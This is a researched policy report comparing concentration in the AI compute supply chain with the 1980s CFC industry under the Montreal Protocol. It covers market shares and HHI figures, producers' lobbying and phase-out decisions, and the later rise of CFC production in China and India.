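# Concentration among frontier AI developers and chip suppliers, compared with the CFC producers of the 1980s

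## Why the number of producers matters, and how it is measured

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, about twenty chemical companies made most of the world's supply. Accounts of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted these gases, often give the small number of producers as one reason it could work. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also depends on few firms. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and several stages of making the chips they use each have a dominant or sole supplier.

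One weakness of the comparison is that the number of producers may not stay low. CFC production later spread to China and India, and AI may be spreading too, through new Chinese developers, models that anyone can download, and methods that reach the same result with less computing power. Measuring concentration therefore requires both counting the producers and estimating how long their number will stay low.

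### What the Montreal Protocol limited

CFCs date from the 1930s. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the treaty's chief US negotiator, wrote that they were attractive because they are stable, non-toxic, non-flammable and fairly cheap to make. By the 1970s, their largest uses were in aerosol cans, refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and cleaning solvents, according to Hammitt in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Only a few firms, mostly in industrial countries, made the CFCs that a great many others used. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases rise intact into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

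The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (printed by the British government in 1990) set ceilings on five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases containing bromine. For the CFCs, it froze each country's production and consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then lowered the ceiling to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The ceilings applied to a total weighted by the harm each gas does to ozone, so a country could cut whichever gas it found easiest to give up. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head each year could delay every step by ten years. Negotiators call them Article 5 countries, after the article that grants the delay.

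Less than 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escape during production, according to McDonald's *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1989), a report that Pacific Northwest Laboratory prepared for the US Department of Energy. Nearly all the rest escapes later, when people use, test or throw away the products. McDonald explains that the Protocol regulates each country's production, consumption and trade because the users were too scattered to monitor. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs figures without observing users.

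Earlier controls on use support the same conclusion. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and a handful of other countries followed with full or partial bans. According to McDonald's figures for the companies that reported to the main trade association, combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked at 812,522 tonnes in 1974, fell below 600,000 in 1982, and climbed back to 806,476 by 1987 as growth in other countries and other applications replaced the lost demand. The true total for 1987 was higher, since neither the Soviet Union nor China reported.

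The Protocol also included measures to keep the number of producers small. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of it taking effect. From 1993, exporting countries could no longer subtract shipments to non-parties when calculating their consumption. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties, and to give no new subsidies or credits for exports that would help them build plants.

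### The chain behind an AI model

The nearest equivalent in AI to a CFC plant is a chain of several industries. It begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machines go to foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia is the main designer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 per cent. Such processors, built or adapted for training and running AI models, are called AI accelerators.

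Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and AI developers own them or rent time on them. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The computing power used is called compute, and engineers measure a training run's total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. The finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy without another training run, which makes it less like a chemical.

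### What few producers do for a regulator, and for the industry

The most obvious benefit of having few producers is that there are fewer plants to inspect. Most countries used CFCs but few produced them, so a government that knew how much its own factories made knew most of what it had to report.

Bargaining is also easier with few producers, because someone has to persuade, compensate or compel each firm that must give something up, and a small group can organise its own side of the deal. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, contrasts the few large CFC producers with the firms that used the gases, which ranged from small refrigeration workshops to large electronics companies and were too diverse to act together. In late 1987 and early 1988 the producers set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of substitutes, with thirteen founding members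 from around the world.

When an industry has few producers, one firm can also break its united front by defecting. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits on the growth of CFC emissions, and Falkner credits that single move with destroying the industry's unity. No one firm could have done so in an industry of two hundred equal firms.

The same features help the industry resist. A company with a large market share would bear a large share of a regulation's cost, so it has reason to pay for its own studies and lobbyists, and three or four such companies can agree on a position quickly. According to Benedick, the European Community was the main opponent of controls, and its position rested largely on data and claims from a few companies, among them ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. He reports that company executives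 often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was negotiating against these delegations, so he is not a neutral witness, though a detail as specific as the letterhead seems unlikely to be invented.

The producers kept their influence after they changed sides. Falkner writes that governments never seriously considered running their own research into substitutes, so officials relied on the chemical companies to learn how fast a phase-out could go. The companies favoured HCFCs, which are closely related to CFCs but do less harm to ozone, and which the 1987 Protocol did not restrict. They expanded production of one HCFC even though scientists were warning by 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. *A Critical Review of the Successful CFC Phase-Out* (2010) calls the Protocol a "best-case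 scenario" for CFC producers. It contrasts the CFC phase-out with the slower one for methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting gas, where American firms had less to gain from change. This evidence suggests that concentration gives the leading firms more influence over regulation, whether they support it or oppose it.

Other conditions also favoured the treaty, and any of them might explain part of its success. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) cites the availability of substitutes, the industry's small size, and the fact that the producers sold other chemicals and could survive without CFCs. The industry was small compared with fossil fuels, but Benedick spoke of billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help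 for poorer countries, but not the number of producers. The consensus was less firm than this suggests. Benedick recalled that the arguments for controls rested on unproven theories during the talks, and that an international panel confirmed ozone losses over the northern hemisphere only in March 1988, six months after the signing. How much concentration contributed remains a matter of judgement, because the negotiations can't be repeated with two hundred producers.

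### Shares, barriers and chokepoints

A firm's market share is its percentage of the sales, output or capacity in a market. To turn a list of shares into one number, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, and n is the number of firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If n firms have equal shares, the index is 10,000 divided by n, so four equal firms score 2,500 and twenty score 500. Squaring gives extra weight to the big firms, so four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 5,200, about twice as much as four equal ones.

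The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. In 2020, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract chipmaking at the generations labelled 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the remaining 10. That gives an HHI of 8,200, as concentrated as a market with 1.2 equal firms. In contract chipmaking of every generation, the two companies together held 74.3 per cent. The narrow definition is the better guide to which firms could supply a frontier developer, while the broad one is more useful for identifying firms that have factories and engineers to start from.

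The index does not measure how easily a new firm could enter the market. The obstacles, called entry barriers, include the cost of a plant, the years it takes to build and master, patents, unwritten know-how, equipment that only one company sells, and sometimes the law. Suppose one company makes a gas by a process any chemistry graduate could look up, in a plant that takes a year to build. The HHI is 10,000, but if a regulator halves the company's output, the price rises and pays for a second plant, quite possibly in a country that never signed the agreement. The regulator's control lasts only about as long as it takes to build that plant. If three companies instead share equally the market for a machine that took each of them fifteen years to develop, the HHI is only 3,333, yet a limit on those three would hold for a long time.

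A chokepoint is a stage of production whose suppliers are so few and so slow to replace that whoever controls it can restrict everything downstream. EUV lithography is the usual example in AI, since the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Downstream producers must also be unable to do without the stage, so whether it is a chokepoint depends as much on substitutes and improvements in method as on rival suppliers.

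### The argument for governing compute

The AI half of the comparison draws heavily on a paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, policy institutes and the frontier developer OpenAI. They begin with the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms (the methods of training), compute, and the people who combine them. Once published, data and algorithms can spread anywhere almost for free, but chips are physical objects. They argue that four properties of chips make them the best place for a government to intervene.

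Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. They rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of these. Large-scale compute is detectable because a training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households; by one estimate in their paper, only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, and quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their speed. Concentrated supply strengthens the other three properties because a regulator can follow chips outward from a few factories. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, another physical input that few can produce, but their reasoning is close to McDonald's account of CFCs, since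 both favour controlling the scarce input upstream when its downstream uses are too many to watch.

They also had reason to think the barrier to entry was rising. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, a leading training run grows sixteenfold in two years, and its hardware cost grows roughly eightfold.

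Much of the case against the argument appears in the paper itself. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given capability each year, so more developers can reach it. Sastry and colleagues reply that the frontier also moves, and that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from the few who can afford the most. Even so, control would cover only the newest capabilities, which is a problem if an older one is already dangerous. Some harmful systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took about a hundredth of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Denying chips to a country also gives it a stronger motive to build its own supply chain. Finally, governments and companies would want to take over any central control of compute, and the example of the European CFC delegations is a reason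 to take that risk seriously.

A year later, Grey and Segerie drew on the Protocol as a model for AI but added that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors, and has more immediate competitive stakes. Chip counts are also a poorer measure of harm than CFC quantities. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same harm to ozone whoever releases it, whereas a thousand accelerators may train a translation tool or something far more dangerous, and a satellite picture of the data centre will not show which.

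### Four questions for each case

Ten cases, two from the CFC industry and eight from AI, allow a comparison if each answers the same questions:

1. How many suppliers are there, and how large is the biggest?
2. How hard is entry, in money, years and skill?
3. Where can someone count the output, or stop it?
4. What would a newcomer need, and who could refuse to supply it?

Shares and the HHI answer the first question, but only for the date of the figures. The answer to the second indicates how long those figures are likely to hold. The third had a simple answer for CFCs, the factory gate and the customs post, but along the AI chain the answer changes from link to link, from a machine the size of a bus to a file on a disk. The fourth overlaps with the second but is more practical. Two industries may be equally hard to enter, but a government can do little if the obstacle is raising a great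 deal of money, and a good deal if a newcomer must buy a machine from a particular company that needs an export licence to ship it. The Protocol's clauses on exporting plants and technology were an attempt to address the fourth question while the answer was still a few firms in a few countries.

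## The CFC manufacturers of the 1980s

The figure of about twenty producers matches the industry's own count. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, collected production figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 from manufacturers in many countries, and an accounting firm added them up. The association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists twenty companies. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977, and Du Pont Canada is listed separately from the American DuPont. That leaves eighteen independent producers in 1981, or nineteen if Du Pont Canada is counted as one.

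### The companies and their subsidiaries

Five of the active companies were American: DuPont, Allied Chemical, Pennwalt, Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical, and Essex Chemical, which made CFCs under the name Racon. Four were Japanese: Asahi Glass, Daikin, Mitsui Fluorochemicals, and Showa Denko. West Germany had Hoechst and Kali-Chemie, Britain had ICI and ISC Chemicals, and France had Ugine Kuhlmann and Chloé Chimie. The others were Akzo in the Netherlands, Montefluos in Italy, and Australian Fluorine Chemical.

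The same parent companies also owned many plants elsewhere. DuPont's return covered subsidiaries in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the Netherlands, and Allied's covered Mexico and Canada. Hoechst reported for Brazil and Spain, and Ugine Kuhlmann for Venezuela, Spain and Australia. Kali-Chemie also had a Spanish company, so all three Spanish producers on the list had German or French parents. The twenty entries cover production in at least fifteen countries, with head offices in only nine. Some subsidiaries may have been joint ventures that the parent only partly controlled.

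The Montreal Protocol limits CFC output country by country, but a company's head office abroad could decide to leave the business. A government in Brazil or Mexico that wanted to forecast its CFC supply therefore had to ask companies in Delaware or Frankfurt as well as local factories.

### What the count left out

The Chemical Manufacturers Association also estimated output from companies that did not report. It listed two Indian and two Argentine firms in a separate table, but the Argentine firms had closed in 1979 and the Indian firms produced only about 1,300 tonnes in 1981. The Soviet Union was a much bigger omission. Its published figures for 1968 to 1975 showed growth of 18 per cent a year, and the compilers assumed that this growth continued. They put Eastern Europe's output at 15 per cent of the Soviet level and China's at zero.

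On those assumptions, the listed companies made 1,407 million pounds of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981 and other producers made 267 million, or 16 per cent of the world total. The other producers' share was about 7 per cent for CFC-11 and 22 per cent for CFC-12. Most of their estimated output is extrapolation, since growth of 18 per cent a year multiplies output by 2.7 in six years. If Soviet and East European output had stayed at its 1975 level, other producers would have made only about 7 per cent of the two gases combined.

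The figures for the listed companies are firmer, but they too depend on honest reporting, since the accountants worked from questionnaires and said they had not tried to verify the answers. Governments could not give the public a better count even after the treaty. According to McDonald, countries sent their production data to the United Nations Environment Programme, which held them in absolute confidence. When a country has only one or two producers, publishing its total would come close to revealing a company's output. Having few firms can therefore make an industry easier for a regulator to monitor but more difficult for outsiders to track.

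The association's count also covered only two gases. It left out CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, and with it much of the Japanese industry. In 1986 CFC-113 made up 63,578 of the 132,925 tonnes of controlled CFCs shipped in Japan.

### Market shares in the United States

Figures for each company are available for one country, the United States. In December 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) required everyone who had produced, imported or exported the controlled chemicals in 1986 to report that activity within 30 days. EPA then gave each producer a baseline allowance equal to its 1986 production. The Code of Federal Regulations still lists these allowances in *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*.

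The online version has some figures in the wrong rows. Laroche's allowances for CFC-11 and CFC-12 appear under CFC-12 and CFC-113, and DuPont's 58,553,000 kilograms of CFC-113 appear under CFC-114. As printed, the CFC-11 and CFC-12 rows add up to about 223,000 tonnes. After correction, they add up to 238,560 tonnes, close to the 238,000 that McDonald gives for American output in 1986. The table below uses the corrected rows, in thousands of tonnes. The errors do not affect any company's total.

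| Company | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | CFC-113 | CFC-114 and CFC-115 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 33.8 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 8.4 | 165.6 | 50.4% |
| Allied-Signal | 23.1 | 35.7 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 82.1 | 25.0% |
| Elf Atochem | 21.8 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 | 52.9 | 16.1% |
| Laroche | 12.9 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 8.6% |
| All companies | 91.6 | 147.0 | 80.3 | 9.9 | 328.8 | 100% |
| HHI (rounded) | 2,800 | 3,100 | 6,000 | 7,400 | 3,500 | |

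The index for the whole market is:

HHI = 50.4² + 25.0² + 16.1² + 8.6² ≈ 3,500

This is about as concentrated as a market with three equal firms. Weighting each gas by its harm to ozone, as the Protocol does, lowers the index only to about 3,400. Concentration varies more from one gas to another. Four companies shared CFC-11 production fairly evenly, while only DuPont and Allied-Signal made CFC-113.

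The names are those of later owners. McDonald lists Racon, Pennwalt and Kaiser as separate American producers, and reports that Atochem, a subsidiary of the French group Elf Aquitaine, had recently bought Racon. Elf Aquitaine had also offered to buy Pennwalt, the third-largest American producer, and the Federal Trade Commission was still reviewing the offer in 1989. If Elf Atochem's allowance combines what Racon and Pennwalt made in 1986, there were five producers that year and the true index was a little lower. The difference would be largest, at 130 points, if the two firms had been the same size.

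Including imports hardly changes the result. CustomsMobile's copy of the companion table of consumption allowances includes the American branches of Hoechst, ICI and Kali-Chemie, but their CFC-11 allowances total less than 2,000 tonnes, compared with 32,000 tonnes for DuPont.

The world market was less concentrated than the American one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's CFC sales of $600 million a year were about a quarter of world supply. If seventeen other firms shared the rest equally, the world HHI would be about 960. If three other firms had 25 per cent each, it would be 2,500, the maximum when no firm has more than a quarter. The true value lay somewhere between, and the American figure of 3,500 would be a poor guide to how many companies a worldwide agreement had to satisfy.

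### Output by region

McDonald also gives the reporting companies' combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for 1986 and 1987, in thousands of tonnes:

| Region | 1986 | 1987 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | 372 | 376 | 1.1% |
| United States | 238 | 242 | 1.7% |
| Other countries | 139 | 189 | 36.0% |
| Total | 749 | 807 | 7.7% |

The European Community made half the total in 1986. It exported 111,449 tonnes, or 30 per cent of its output, so a cut in European production would affect buyers well beyond Europe. Japan, which announced a figure of about 73,000 tonnes for 1986, probably ranked third. About 50,000 of the 58,000 tonnes added in 1987 came from outside the Community and the United States, so most of the growth was no longer in the countries with the most producers. McDonald remarks on the contrast but does not explain it, and such a large jump in one year may partly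 reflect changes in reporting.

### How hard it was to start making CFCs

*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) traces the first synthesis of CFCs to the Belgian scientist Frédéric Swarts in the 1890s. Researchers at General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and the company patented them and perfected the manufacturing process with DuPont. By the 1980s the patents no longer gave protection, as Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, pointed out in a remark that *Du Pont*, a paper critical of the company, takes from *New Scientist*.

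Materials were no great obstacle either. The main feedstock for CFCs is carbon tetrachloride. The Code of Federal Regulations lists eight companies with American allowances to make it, including Dow and Vulcan, so no single supplier could have kept a newcomer out. Taiwan made no CFCs at the time, but Formosa Plastics planned to start production there in 1989, even though the government had removed CFCs from its list of encouraged products two years earlier.

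If entry was this easy, low profits are the most likely explanation for the small number of producers. CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues. Falkner writes that DuPont's margins on them were below average, especially after the ozone controversy began and the American aerosol market collapsed, and that Hoechst regarded them as a low-profit bulk product. *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry*, a survey with data from 1960, lists Union Carbide alongside DuPont among the world's producers, but Union Carbide later left the business. A market like this can have few firms for decades without having a chokepoint, because other firms are able to enter but have no reason to.

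Regulation then created another barrier to entry. Under the EPA rules for 1991, nobody could make a controlled CFC without allowances, which the agency had given to the firms that were producing in 1986, so a newcomer would have had to obtain them from an existing holder. Each producer received allowances for 85 per cent of its baseline that year, and every kilogram above its allowances counted as a separate violation. Spills of a hundred pounds or more counted as production. The bookkeeping was manageable because so few firms held allowances. The EPA rules could not stop production in countries without such rules, and production later grew in China and India.

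Giving quotas to a few existing firms also risked making them richer. If a 20 per cent cut in output raised the price by 40 per cent, for example, sales revenue would rise by 12 per cent while production costs fell. In August 1988, as it set the first quotas, the EPA proposed ways to limit these gains, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*.

### DuPont changes its position twice

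The limits DuPont supported in 1986 would only have capped the growth of emissions. After the treaty was signed in 1987, neither producers nor users accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible. On 15 March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel published its findings of ozone loss. Later that month DuPont told the EPA and several members of Congress that the treaty's 50 per cent cut was too weak, and that its own goal was a total phase-out of the most damaging CFCs. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, set the turn of the century as the target date. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas also urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster, which would bind his competitors as well.

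DuPont's managers attributed the decision to the science, and the timing supports their account. Falkner accepts that the findings mattered but doesn't think they were decisive. The panel had neither proved that CFCs caused the loss nor called for a particular policy. DuPont could have defended the 1987 treaty as a reasonable compromise, as most user industries did. Falkner thinks the company saw where the science was heading and moved first so it could help design an orderly phase-out.

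Other accounts give more weight to money. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. They also think the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of purely American regulation played a part. DuPont argued in a position statement that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise substitutes, and that with the right incentives they could be available in volume in roughly five years. An EPA team of experts estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs. No company could sell them widely while its rivals could keep selling the cheaper product, so a company ahead in substitutes had good reason to want a limit that applied to everyone.

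DuPont was probably ahead on substitutes. Falkner reports that it had spent some $70 million on them in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. It was still a gamble, because alternatives for key uses were at least five years away and Japanese and other competitors were working on them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A pure profit motive also fits badly with the company's long resistance. INSEAD's case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) describes nearly two decades of wavering before the announcement.

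The decision was easier for DuPont because CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. This was separate from the effect of concentration. DuPont's half of the American market meant it could shift the whole debate, but if it had depended on CFCs, it would have had far more reason to shift the debate in the opposite direction.

### Hoechst, and the date of the phase-out

Something similar happened in Germany, where Hoechst was the biggest CFC producer, though CFCs made up about 0.5 per cent of its annual turnover of around 40 billion marks. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, Hoechst said it supported an eventual phase-out and promised to stop production by 1999. In April 1989 it brought the date forward to 1995. Solvay, by then the only other producer in Germany, adopted the same target. Hoechst stopped in 1994, the first chemical company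 to do so.

Greenpeace had been campaigning against Hoechst since late 1987. Falkner doubts that the campaign explains the company's decision, because Hoechst had made it before the campaign peaked in the summer of 1989, when activists climbed cranes at the Frankfurt plant. The company was moving into more profitable speciality chemicals and didn't want bad publicity over a minor product. With both domestic producers committed, the German government adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95 per cent by 1995 and pressed the rest of the European Community to go faster.

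The leading firms could also slow the phase-out. At the 1990 London meeting, the European Community wanted to end CFCs by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. Falkner attributes this difference largely to the companies, because Hoechst was ready for an early date and DuPont was doubtful. The parties agreed on 2000, but in 1992 they moved the date for most CFCs to 1996 after an expert panel found that industry was replacing them much faster than expected.

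By then the United States had the opposite problem. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American car makers were only starting that year to install air conditioning that used a new coolant, and 140 million cars still needed CFCs for servicing. After lobbying by the car industry, the government asked DuPont, which supplied half the market, to keep producing for another year. Falkner calls the request highly embarrassing for both sides, since they had been working together to speed up the phase-out.

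### Joint testing and separate products

The producers had worked together on research long before the treaty. In 1972 DuPont invited manufacturers from around the world to discuss what happened to fluorocarbons in the environment. Nineteen companies then formed a research panel under the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which eventually paid for at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories, according to Andersen and colleagues. The industry still attacked the science after Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974.

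The two joint programmes that followed the Protocol had a narrower purpose. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) examined how the substitutes would behave in the atmosphere and affect ecosystems, and the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicology Testing (PAFT) tested whether they were poisonous. Membership grew from thirteen producers to seventeen by the mid-1990s. Andersen and colleagues say that pooling the work avoided duplication, let the companies pick respected scientists, and persuaded environmental authorities more quickly.

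The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported an early agreement in which eight producers, including DuPont, Atochem and Daikin, would share toxicity tests on a single compound, HCFC-141b. The tests would cost $2 million to $3 million, and by sharing them the companies hoped to finish in five years instead of six or seven. Eight firms can divide a testing programme fairly easily, and all of them needed the same results.

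The producers did not share manufacturing methods. Falkner describes a fierce race in which only companies with large research budgets and a worldwide CFC business could expect to succeed. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a coolant without chlorine, before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. An ordinary chemical company already had most of what it needed to make CFCs, so the phase-out moved the leading producers into a business where their size and research mattered more.

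The small number of producers had made joint testing simple but had not given them the same interests, and the race also divided them politically. DuPont, Elf Atochem and Montedison expanded production of HCFCs, which still harm ozone, while also developing HFCs. ICI added no new HCFC capacity and told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. As a result, the Americans and most Europeans reversed their positions in the negotiations of the early 1990s. The Europeans, apart from the French, now argued for faster limits on HCFCs, and the United States resisted.

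### The firms that used CFCs

Falkner's main qualification is that the producers did not control what happened to their customers. He credits the chemical companies with a good deal of "technological power", his term for a company's ability to direct innovation and bring it to market, but their power over each use of CFCs depended on whether the buyers needed them. Andersen and colleagues go further, estimating that only 15 per cent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances switched to HFCs. Other technologies, better containment or doing without accounted for the remaining 85 per cent. Stephen Andersen had organised several programmes for user companies and may be inclined to stress their part, but even if the share for HFCs were much larger, most of the change would still fall outside the producers' plans.

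Aerosols were the easiest case, since American manufacturers had already stopped using CFC propellants in the 1970s. European producers suggested HCFC-22 as the replacement. Then a few aerosol companies, including Johnson Wax, began advertising products as "ozone friendly", and the others felt they could no longer defend HCFCs. The European industry switched to hydrocarbons, which cost more to install but less to use. The chemical companies lost that market, and European governments went into the 1990 talks knowing they could accept deeper cuts.

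The electronics industry is a better test of how much power concentration gave CFC producers. In the United States only DuPont and Allied-Signal made CFC-113, with an HHI of about 6,000, and chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The American military required CFC solvents for the equipment it bought. Yet in 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a product derived from natural materials could clean circuit boards. Other companies changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a substitute. Although the two suppliers held the whole American market, they had no chokepoint because their customers found ways to do without CFC-113.

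The customers included a few large companies that could reach factories the CFC producers and American regulators could not. AT&T, the Canadian firm Nortel and the EPA set up a cooperative that developed and spread the new cleaning methods. Its members found that multinational companies, including their own, accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of solvent use in Thailand, so they organised a pledge to end that use within a year of ending it at home. Electronics companies also told suppliers that they would buy only parts made without ozone-depleting substances, and offered to help pay for the change.

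Refrigeration manufacturers, by contrast, had close ties to the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new coolant. The sector's use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. The chemical companies lost part of this market too, after Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German firm, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons in 1992. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. This hurt Hoechst, which had been expanding its production of HFCs. In North America safety rules effectively kept the new refrigerators out, and large commercial systems everywhere kept using HCFCs and HFCs from the chemical companies.

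## CFC production in China and India

Developing countries made about 5 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986 and about three-quarters ten years later, when China alone made roughly a third. Their share rose mostly because richer countries cut production by almost a million tonnes a year, while developing countries added about 50,000. The extra output still mattered because it came from many small plants that the treaty could do little to prevent and that richer countries eventually paid to close.

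### How much production moved

*Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) lists 22 countries with CFC plants in 1986, nine of them Article 5 countries. The larger plants in developed countries made roughly 95 per cent of the total. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2019) puts world output that year at 1.07 million tonnes. That leaves at most about 54,000 tonnes for the nine Article 5 countries, including China and India.

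TEAP estimates that Article 5 countries produced an average of 108,000 tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997, and that all other countries produced 34,000 tonnes in 1996. The table combines these estimates, in thousands of tonnes.

| | 1986 | Mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 countries | 54 | 108 |
| Other countries | 1,016 | 34 |
| World | 1,070 | 142 |
| Article 5 share | 5% | 76% |

Changing one row at a time shows roughly how much each cause contributed. If Article 5 output had doubled while other countries kept producing at their 1986 rate, the Article 5 share would have risen only to about 10 per cent. If the other countries had cut as they did and Article 5 output had stayed at 54,000 tonnes, the share would have reached 61 per cent. The inputs are rough, but rounding could not account for a gap this large.

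India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) reports that industrialised countries cut their CFC use by about 335,000 tonnes between 1986 and 1990, while developing countries increased theirs by 7,400 tonnes. Those totals left out China and India, which had only recently joined the treaty and had not yet reported their figures.

Figures for China and India are less complete. China's baseline, from which the Montreal Protocol measured its later cuts, was 47,004 tonnes a year, weighted by harm to ozone. That was about 44 per cent of output in developing (Article 5) countries in the mid-1990s and a third of the world total. China's production must have grown quickly, but the rate is uncertain because the industry survey for 1981 only assumed that the country made none.

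India received $82 million in compensation for closing its plants, compared with China's $150 million. At China's rate per tonne, India's payment would correspond to output of about 26,000 tonnes a year. This is only a guide because the payments depended on lost profits, but even half that amount would be ten times the 1,300 tonnes that India made in 1981.

The evidence that China added new production is stronger for HCFC-22. According to TEAP, Chinese factories made 484,000 tonnes in 2009 and 645,000 tonnes in 2017, when they accounted for 68 per cent of the world total. Output in countries outside Article 5 also rose over those years, from 196,000 to 222,000 tonnes, so closures there cannot explain the Chinese growth. Most of the extra gas went into making other chemicals, especially fluoropolymers.

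### Why it was easy to start

Most CFC plants used a reaction named after Frédéric Swarts, who first made the gases. The operator feeds carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride into a heated, pressurised vessel that contains an antimony catalyst. Fluorine atoms then replace chlorine atoms one at a time:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ + HCl

The first product is CFC-11 and the second is CFC-12. Both leave the top of the vessel as vapour, and further equipment separates them and washes out the hydrogen chloride. An operator can vary the share of CFC-11 from 30 to 70 per cent fairly easily by changing the temperature, pressure and catalyst. TEAP says many combinations of settings work about equally well, so a new producer didn't need to learn a rival's exact recipe. The vessel can be ordinary mild steel. The main hazard is that the mixture sometimes becomes corrosive enough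 after a change of conditions to eat through thick metal within hours.

Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes 1.14 to 1.25 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and less than a fifth of a tonne of hydrogen fluoride. Factories can't avoid making some carbon tetrachloride when they produce dichloromethane, a solvent, and chloroform, the raw material for HCFC-22. A country with a growing chemical industry therefore ends up with the main ingredient for CFCs, and has to convert the surplus into something else or pay to destroy it. Seidel and colleagues attribute China's rapid expansion to cheap raw materials, low energy prices and its centres of chemical expertise.

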